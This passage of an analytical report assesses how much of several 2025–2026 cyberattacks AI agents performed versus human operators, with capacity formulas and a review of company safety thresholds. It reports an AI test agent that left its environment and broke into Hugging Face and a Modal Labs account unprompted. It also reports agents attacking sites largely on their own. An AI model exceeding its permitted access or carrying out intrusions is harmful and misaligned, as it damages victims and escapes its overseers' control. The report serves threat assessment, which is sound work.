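Anthropic concludes that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", but the details are better evidence of tactical decisions than strategic ones. Claude's "profit plans" offered several ways to make money from each victim, such as extorting the organization or selling its data, and a person presumably chose among them. If so, the allocation table should list the analysis under Claude and the decision under a person. Claude's role in the break-ins is also unclear. Anthropic describes it as "providing guidance", which suggests an adviser, but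 says elsewhere that Claude performed operations "on-keyboard". Anthropic did not publish an AI share for this case or the count of commands that others would need to calculate one.

### Six hours, not counting the preparation

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on how attackers use AI, describes a criminal who carried out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for agents. The chatbot helped plan and build the system, and the agents then scanned for login details and collected them. SiliconANGLE adds that the agents handled errors without an operator.

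The six hours probably exclude two pieces of preparation. The attacker first broke into an organization's cloud systems, where the agents then ran. SecurityBrief Asia mentions this break-in before the six hours of planning, building and execution, and none of these accounts attributes it to AI. The attacker also had playbooks ready for the agents to follow. If a person spent 20 hours writing them (an invented figure), people would account for at least 20 of 26 hours, or 77 percent. The playbooks may have taken much less time, since an attacker can copy them or have AI write them.

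Investigators working from the victim's side rarely know about a prompt and playbooks. CyberInsider reports that Google's findings draw partly on investigations by Mandiant, its incident response unit. Because the agents worked from the victim's own cloud, the victim's records probably included what would normally be on the attacker's server.

### Two attackers whose sessions researchers could read

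An inexperienced attacker left a much fuller record. He had copied his agents, Claude Code and Codex, onto someone else's server. The owner discovered them and gave the attacker's whole working directory to the research group OALABS. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes what the group found in more than 1,000 sessions, which included his prompts and the models' reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI could each have seen only their own model's part of the activity.

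The attacker often gave instructions as vague as "recon this". Claude then researched the target, found a way in, checked that it had access, and collected the data. For each successful attack, it also wrote a report estimating what the data was worth. The attacker did the preparation himself, at least by obtaining the server and several Claude installations stolen from other people. The logs don't show whether he made money from the data. He may have failed to, or he may have sold it without involving the agents.

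An attacker with little skill can still be heavily involved. This one used a thousand sessions and breached 14 companies, which is more than 70 sessions per company. Some of the sessions belonged to failed attacks, and in one he asked Claude to help edit his résumé, but he evidently spent a lot of time giving instructions. Counting his interventions would therefore suggest heavy involvement, even though he supplied almost no knowledge.

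Another attacker gave far fewer instructions. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found hackers using about two dozen exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source agent platform, and could watch their agents at work. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the most active of these hackers, a Chinese speaker whose instructions took up fewer than 100 Chinese characters. In about three weeks, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 e-commerce sites and got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies.

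The successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours each. If the failed attempts lasted as long, the average number of sites under attack at once over three weeks (504 hours) was

1,200 × 23 ÷ 504 = 55

Nobody could closely follow 55 attacks at once, day and night. This supports Fagerland's view that the agents worked almost entirely by themselves, although the failed attempts may have been shorter, so fewer than 55 attacks may have run at once.

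Fagerland also said that such agents could carry out complex intrusions "from start to finish". The evidence from this campaign is strong for reconnaissance and initial access but weaker for what came after. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the hack had affected only a separate site with product support information. Some of these attacks may have involved no movement inside a network, by either a person or an agent.

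The hacker chose the kind of target (online shops in four countries) and the preferred methods. Fagerland estimated that the model usage cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in, including the cost of failed attempts. That cost affects how many attacks to expect, but it excludes the hacker's time.

### Three servers, three divisions of labor

TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, compared three servers that attackers had used against organizations in Japan and left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that all three held traces of AI, but that people had done very different amounts of the work.

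| Server | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in October 2026 | 44 agents on an open-source platform handled the work from reconnaissance to data removal and reporting | Set up the platform; little else is visible |
| A 24-day campaign in August and September 2026 | Helped with planning and writing tools | Led the attacks |
| At least six campaigns from January to October 2026 | Helped to write tools and scripts | Everything else |

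TrendAI inferred the first arrangement partly from reports on at least 19 organizations. The reports all had the same format and an index of evidence, so they looked like the product of a fixed process rather than an operator's notes. A person using a template could produce the same reports, so the presence of the platform itself is stronger evidence. TrendAI describes the activity against the 19 organizations as validation, meaning tests of whether weaknesses were real. The platform can automate a whole attack, but it did not necessarily take data from all 19.

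The third server shows that AI can also do preparatory work. An assessor who counted only the steps of the attacks would give AI a share near zero, even if it had written most of the operator's tools. TrendAI judged this operator to be experienced and found no evidence that the same people operated any two of the servers.

### What "no human in the loop" means

In November 2026, Google reported a system it calls exploit_agent, found on another exposed server. The system monitors new security fixes to popular web software, identifies the flaw each one repairs, writes an attack for sites that have not yet installed the fix, and runs it. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's claim that attackers had, for the first time, automated both the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop".

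A person is "in the loop" if the system has to wait for her before it can continue. If she only watches and can stop it, she is often said to be "on the loop". Google's claim therefore means that no step between the publication of a fix and the attack had to wait for a person's decision. People could still have done many other things, including everything before the loop started and after it ended.

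The estimate also depends on which stages of the attack were automated, and accounts differ. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that the attackers had automated finding the flaw, writing the attack code, and using it to gain unauthorized access. That covers initial access and part of reconnaissance. Otto's article makes a larger claim, that the attack ran "end-to-end" with nobody in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more carefully described a system set up to go from a fix to an attempted break-in "without a person steering each step".

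Google has not identified who built exploit_agent. The comments in its files are in Russian, so a Russian speaker may have developed it, operated it, or both. Somebody connected it to several AI models and put it on a server.

People also supplied the keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid AI service. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, quotes a comment in the configuration file with an instruction to enter them "right here, not in the chat". The comment was evidently meant for someone other than its author. A coding assistant might have written the file and left the comment for its user. In that case AI did part of the building, but a person still had to get the keys and enter them.

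It is less certain who chose the targets. Data on the server pointed mainly to French websites in media, entertainment and education. An operator probably chose them, since a system that follows software fixes has no obvious reason to settle on those sites by itself. But Google inferred this focus from the victims, and the public accounts mention no instruction that names these targets.

The server also held stolen data and scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and keeping access. At least some of the scripts were used, but the accounts don't show whether the agents or a person ran them. Movement inside the network and data theft therefore belong under "unclear".

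Evidence from a server supports claims about how a system was designed better than claims about how much of the work people did. Code that never asks for approval proves that the system could attack unattended, but the code would look the same if the operator had restarted the system every morning or repaired half of its attacks by hand. Cihon and colleagues' ratings of agent code have the same limit.

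The phrase "in the loop" has no fixed meaning. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic wrote that people "remained in the loop by setting the targets of attacks and reviewing exfiltration". By that standard, exploit_agent probably had a person in the loop too, since somebody seems to have set its targets. The two companies could therefore describe the same operation in opposite ways and both be right by their own definitions.

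Anthropic's cases also show what people do around an automated loop. In a Russian espionage operation, the human operator mainly revised the instructions for its workflows. A group of Chinese-speaking operators had agents that searched for flaws even while the operators were away, but the operators developed the system, read its output, and took part when it produced a way into a network. A count of human approvals would be close to zero in both cases and would miss nearly all of this human work.

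Google's word "first" also needs the qualification Vanderlee gave when she called it the first example "that we identified". Anthropic's September report had already described agents that found and exploited weaknesses in live websites without supervision. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* summarizes research by Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, on an operator who sent an agent against about 460 targets with a single command in May 2026. Most of the autonomous attempts failed, and the confirmed results were data taken from three devices and control of 11 other systems. The new feature of exploit_agent seems to be that it could begin an attack whenever a software maker published a fix, whereas the operator Unit 42 studied still had to give a command.

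### The Hugging Face breach, which nobody ordered

Set side by side, the cases have one thing in common.

| Case | Preparation and target selection | Reconnaissance and initial access | Movement, data collection and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Person set priorities; Claude's scans supplied candidates | Mostly Claude | Mostly Claude |
| Six-hour campaign | Person, with a chatbot's help | Person for the first break-in; then agents | Agents collected login details; the rest is unclear |
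| 14 companies | Person | Claude | Claude |
| More than 100 companies | Person | Agents | Unclear |
| Platform with 44 agents | Person set it up; choice of targets unclear | Agents | Agents, but unclear how often |
| exploit_agent | Person set it up and probably chose the targets | AI | Unclear |

In the other cases, people did at least some of the preparation, and somebody wanted an attack to happen. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, by contrast, an agent that OpenAI was testing left its intended environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told it to. CybersecAsia's *Rogue AI agent exploited more than AI development platform* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the same agent had apparently also compromised a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

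The AI's share in this case depends on whether human preparation counts. The agent chose the targets and carried out the attack, so its share of the steps and of the decisions is close to 100 percent if preparation is left out, higher than in any case with a criminal behind it. But OpenAI's staff had built or configured the agent, given it a task and supplied the computers it ran on, all of which an assessor would list as human preparation in a criminal operation.

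For this case, the intervention log needs to separate what people asked for from what the agent did beyond it. The log's first entry is the goal a person sets, which was the attack or led directly to it in the other cases but was a test task here. The assessor should also record what access the agent had, because people can make an attack possible without intending it. The log also has no row for a failure to step in, which may be the most important thing people contribute when a test goes wrong. The separate total of time spent watching would at least show whether anybody could have noticed.

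Most of the 17,600 actions failed, so their number is a poor guide to how capable the agent was, though it does show that the agent kept going for a long time without anyone's help. This breach could in principle also be the best documented, because OpenAI could combine its own record of the agent's instructions with the victims' forensics, but the public learned of the second victim through journalists.

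### How assessments changed during 2026

At the start of 2026, experts who followed these attacks closely doubted that AI could carry one out alone. In February, the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues identified no real attack that a general-purpose AI system had carried out from end to end. The same month, Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agents to support their work on malware and tools.

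By May, Google was describing a move toward the "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which the company believed somebody had used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown flaw. That finding was about writing code, and the planned attack may never have happened, because Google discovered it beforehand. In July, TrendAI (2026) reported an agent that had done reconnaissance and moved through a target's network on its own. Robert McArdle, its director of cybercrime research, called AI "a teammate embedded in the operation itself".

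On September 8, Google wrote that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, and it described the trend as incremental. On November 16, it reported exploit_agent. The September report covered activity from the second quarter of the year, so attackers had at least three months, and perhaps more than six, to make this change, rather than the ten weeks between the reports.

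Some of the change comes from what investigators happened to find. Unit 42 published its findings on the operator with the single command at the end of July, about two months after the session it reconstructed. If exploit_agent's owner had secured the server, Google might have repeated its September statement in November, even though the attacks would have been the same.

Whether the new evidence overturns the February assessment depends on what "end to end" includes. Public accounts of exploit_agent establish automation only up to the break-in. In the 14-company case, Claude worked through to data theft, but a person kept giving it instructions. The Hugging Face breach is the clearest example of an agent choosing a target and breaking in without human direction, but it was an accident, not the criminal operation most readers of the assessment would have had in mind.

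These cases can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are. Anthropic states that the cases in its September report are the most notable it found rather than typical misuse. Riley reports that unrestricted agents are easier to detect because they leave a noisy trail, so investigators probably catch a larger fraction of the highly automated attacks than of the quiet ones. AI's role is especially easy to miss when it helped only with the preparation. Without the exposed server, the victims of the third operator TrendAI describes would have had little reason to think that AI was involved.

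## What a measured share says about risk

A high AI share does not by itself make an attack more dangerous. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, personally directing every stage. The AI probably made a smaller share of the decisions than in GTG-1002's campaign, yet GTG-1002 got into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets. To judge the danger, an assessor needs to know how many targets one operator can attack at once, how skilled that operator must be, and how hard it would be to replace the work people still do.

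### How many targets one operator can run at once

Olsen and Goodrich's "attention demand" is the human share of working time. Its inverse, which Olsen and Goodrich call fan-out, estimates how many robots one person can operate. Applied to intrusions, it becomes

operator capacity = (agent time + human time) ÷ human time

An agent that works for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention leaves its operator free for 55 minutes of every hour. She could look after 11 more like it, or 12 in total. The two examples that Anthropic published from GTG-1002's campaign give these capacities:

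| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Lowest capacity | Highest capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scanning to the first moves inside a network | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 70 ÷ 10 = 7 | 242 ÷ 2 = 121 |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 140 ÷ 20 = 7 | 365 ÷ 5 = 73 |

These are the extremes. If longer runs also needed longer reviews, one operator could handle 25 to 31 operations of the first kind or 19 to 25 of the second.

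Small differences in the AI share matter most when the share is already high. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the working time, the human operators have capacity for 5 intrusions at once. At 90 percent they have capacity for 10, and at 99 percent for 100. An error of a few points at this end of the scale hardly changes the description of who did the work, but it can change the estimated number of possible victims by a factor of several.

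The formula assumes that the operator does nothing else, loses no time when switching between targets, and never keeps an agent waiting. The last assumption makes relatively little difference. If run and review times vary at random around averages of two hours and five minutes, the formula gives a capacity of 25, but 25 agents would get through about as much work as 22 that never had to wait. The formula also assumes that there are enough targets, accounts and computers for every agent. Olsen and Goodrich call the opposite case task saturation, where extra robots are useless because they have nothing left to do.

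A more doubtful assumption is that each agent takes the same amount of attention however many there are. Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort per robot to rise, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which Goodrich co-authored, found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people can run. Those models don't separate how long a robot can work unaided from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, and the actual number falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate gets worse. An operator who trusts an agent too little will check it too often, and one who trusts it too much may not notice for an hour that it has stopped. The figure of 121 is therefore an upper limit that a real operator would be unlikely to reach.

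False results lower the capacity further. Suppose an agent works for two hours and the operator reviews its report in five minutes, which gives a capacity of 25. If she also spends 25 minutes finding out whether the reported passwords work, the capacity is

(120 + 30) ÷ 30 = 5

The AI share of working time has fallen only from 96 to 80 percent, but the attacker can now attack a fifth as many targets. Some of the agent's two hours may not count, because Olsen and Goodrich count only the time in which a robot performs acceptably. They warn that a robot heading into a dead end can look as if it is doing well. If the agent spent its last 80 minutes on a password it had invented, only 40 minutes were useful and the attacker's capacity is about 2 targets. Anthropic reported that GTG-1002 had to validate Claude's results carefully, which is hard to do in ten minutes, so even the lowest figure of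 7 may be too high.

An assessor can measure capacity directly on a range. Olsen and Goodrich's methods include adding robots until the results stop improving, and giving the operator more robots than she can use, then checking at regular intervals how many are working effectively. The second method needs fewer runs. Outside the laboratory, the hacker behind the $5,000 campaign may have had about 55 attacks running at once, so a capacity in the tens is plausible, at least for attacks on websites.

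Capacity measures how many attacks are in progress, and most of them may fail. Suppose one agent needs five minutes of its operator's attention per attempt and succeeds 10 percent of the time, while another needs 30 minutes and succeeds 80 percent of the time. The operator spends an average of 50 minutes per successful break-in with the first agent and about 38 with the second. If both agents' attempts last equally long, the second agent has the smaller capacity but achieves more break-ins per hour of the operator's time.

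### What the remaining work demands of people

The minutes a person spends on an intrusion don't show how much skill they needed. Ten minutes at a decision gate might require an expert who can recognize an invented finding, or only someone to approve the next step. In RAND's rerun, the operator needed almost no security knowledge, but the challenges had no defenders. CSIS thinks expertise is still necessary in practice, because less skilled criminals often can't recognize mistakes in what a model gives them. For example, the ransomware programs FunkLocker and RALord share encryption flaws that came from the same AI-generated templates.

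CSIS therefore expects moderately skilled attackers to gain the most, an assessment it takes from the security company CrowdStrike. These attackers know enough to check and use AI's output, but used to lack the staff to work quickly and at scale. If that is right, AI will increase the number of attacks by existing groups more than it increases the number of people able to attack.

Guru and colleagues found a weak correlation, 0.28, between an attacker's technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score among the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. But Claude graded sophistication from the attackers' prompts and tools, so an expert who writes short prompts may look like a novice. The researchers also state that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that unskilled attackers do as well as skilled ones.

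Work that takes skill may still be no obstacle if the attacker can get it elsewhere. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, writes that criminals already sell one another malicious software, phishing campaigns, developers' time and access to company networks. An attacker with the money to buy access could therefore manage with an agent that fails at initial access. Other work, such as building a scaffold, needs doing only once. The attacker does have to choose a victim, but that takes no skill, so it limits hardly anyone.

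The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises AI companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack where AI could give meaningful uplift. An assessor can apply the same idea to each job the agent didn't do by recording how long it took, whether a novice could do it, and whether an attacker could buy it, reuse it or do it with simple software.

### How company frameworks word their thresholds

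AI companies publish frameworks listing the model abilities that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's cyber thresholds refer to autonomy, uplift or both, and none includes a percentage.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful weaknesses. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, uses nearly the same wording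 for its second and third tiers, but adds uplift to the second.

| Threshold | What it concerns | Measurements that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| High: automates whole operations | Autonomy | Complete runs without help, starting outside a protected network |
| High: automates discovery and exploitation | Autonomy in part of an attack | Success without help in reconnaissance and initial access |
| Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws "without human intervention" | Autonomy in part of an attack | The same on many real, well-protected systems, with a log of interventions |
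| Critical: attacks from a general goal | Autonomy | Complete runs in which the goal is the only thing people supply |
| Tier 2: "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" | Uplift | Success rates and costs of small teams with and without AI |

A model could do 90 percent of the work in an attack and still not meet the second Critical condition, because people made one decision that it could not have made. Another model might meet the uplift wording with only 30 percent of the work, if small groups could never have done that part themselves. Operator capacity is especially relevant to the High level because an operator's time is one of the bottlenecks to scaling.

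*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, objects that the High threshold requires "automating", although AI might make human attackers far more effective well before it replaces them. The objection is fair for the two examples the framework names, but the framework introduces them with "including", so other capabilities could also qualify. OpenAI took this broader reading in a post on cyber resilience, where it counted models that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions as High. To test a model against that reading, an assessor would run a trial with people using the model rather than have the model work alone.

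OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company considers Critical. The published evidence is about finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws, and used two previously unknown flaws while solving a newer set. In expert-led assessments, it broke through a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account. This fits the first condition, which is sufficient on its own, but doesn't show how much of a whole intrusion people would still have to do. Astra's success on the Zero Energy range, where it received only an objective, bears more directly on the second condition, though that network had no active defenders.

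OpenAI's announcement also paraphrases the threshold loosely, changing "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". People approved only a few moves in Claude's work for GTG-1002, so that work would fit the looser wording but not the stricter one. An intervention log from the expert-led assessments would show which wording fits Astra.

The thresholds may soon change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023. OpenAI still applied the April 2025 wording to Astra in September.

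Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, is based on Critical Capability Levels, which mark the abilities that call for the strictest safeguards. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. The company's published method for cyber tests, by Rodriguez and colleagues, mainly examines uplift, meaning the time and money AI saves at each stage of an attack. An assessor applying a level based on that method would need to know how much time and money each stage takes with and without AI. The AI share would only help show where the savings came from. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability. If the company published the time and money figures, outsiders could check them.

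### Why counting techniques misses orchestration

Security teams have often judged attackers by the range of techniques they use. Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 was distinguished by orchestration, the agent's linking of one technique to the next, and not by its range of techniques. The agent also changed its approach when it encountered systems nobody had prepared it for.

Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains only about 7 percent of the variation in scores. The kind of technique was a better indicator of risk. The 54 accounts that used AI to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Access to an agent did not distinguish the riskier accounts, because 80 percent of the attackers used Claude Code, and those who used only the chat interface had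 similar scores. Attackers with an agent can evidently still use it mostly as a source of code.

The evidence for orchestration is weaker than the evidence against counting techniques. Campaigns run by an agent score higher partly because the risk score gives extra points for tools that can automate actions. The researchers also report no separate measure of orchestration for the other 831 accounts, so their explanation of GTG-1002's score is an interpretation of one well-documented case. They could test that explanation on the other accounts by recording how many phases each attacker's agent linked without a new instruction.

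### The dispute over the last human tenth

People who accept that AI did most of the work in GTG-1002's campaign still disagree about how much the human work mattered. One view is that it was decisive. Logan Graham testified that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator", and CSIS judges that people remain central to directing AI and validating its output. Guru and colleagues note that a person directed the final download of the stolen data, and they take this to suggest that the operator kept control of the consequential decisions. The best evidence for this view is that Claude produced false results, which someone had to notice. AutoPenBench also supports it. A person's instructions tripled the success rate of an agent that did all the attacking itself, though that agent ran on a model from 2024.

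The opposing view is that people's tenth of the work consisted only of approving what the AI did. A person who controls a decision doesn't necessarily improve it. Users of Claude Code accept 97 percent of requests for single actions, and in the RAND rerun the agent solved every challenge without expert advice. The 2026 attacks in which agents broke into websites with hardly any instructions also support this view. This evidence doesn't prove that GTG-1002's attack would have succeeded without its operators, because the models were newer and many of the targets were probably easier. Repeating a comparable attack on a cyber range, with the 2025 model and automatic approval, would come closest to showing whether the operators were needed.

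For current models, the second view is better supported on networks without active defenders. The question is still open for defended networks, because the tests that favor the agents had no defenders trying to remove them.

CSIS thinks that both sides concentrate on the wrong attacks. It mainly argues that AI makes familiar methods faster and cheaper for people who remain in charge. It cites CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89 percent from 2024 to 2025 and mostly used existing methods. It also cites Microsoft's finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing messages as on traditional ones. North Korean operatives have used AI to get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities, and then do the work. Counting only the steps inside a victim's network would miss almost all of AI's part in that operation.

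Anthropic's data on 832 banned accounts supports CSIS's description of how attackers usually use AI. Of these accounts, 69 percent used it to develop tools and other capabilities, mostly malicious software, and only 6.5 percent used it to move through a network. But between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026, tool development became less common, while searching for accounts inside networks and automated data removal became more common. CSIS's statement that autonomous attacks are "largely aspirational" also predates the most autonomous cases of 2026.

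Hutchins argues that most attackers are not adopting generative AI. Automated attacks are much older than generative AI. The Morris worm spread by itself in 1988, and in 2003 the number of computers infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. Such worms surpass any AI agent in operator capacity, so high capacity alone is not new. Hutchins also points out that the average time attackers take to get from a first foothold to another computer or wider access was already falling before ChatGPT appeared, and reached 29 minutes in 2025. He thinks a simple script could automate much of the work inside a network, and that criminals haven't automated it because they succeed often enough by hand.

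His history is sound, but unlike a worm, which repeats a fixed attack, an agent can change its plan when it meets something unexpected. His case against current AI is weaker because it relies on Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts in April 2026. He estimates that each success would cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several people. AISI put an equally long run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so his estimate is probably far too high even if Mythos Preview cost several times as much per token. GPT-6 Astra has since solved a harder range at a median cost of $429.

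Hutchins's claim about adoption is harder to test. He has spent over a decade studying criminals' own systems, which few people can see, and he rightly notes that the press reports almost every attack involving AI and very few of the others. PromptLock, which news reports called the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a university research project. Anthropic's data can't be used to test the claim, because every account in them belonged to someone already using AI. Estimating how many attackers use AI would require a random sample of intrusions, including those in which nobody had reason to look for it.
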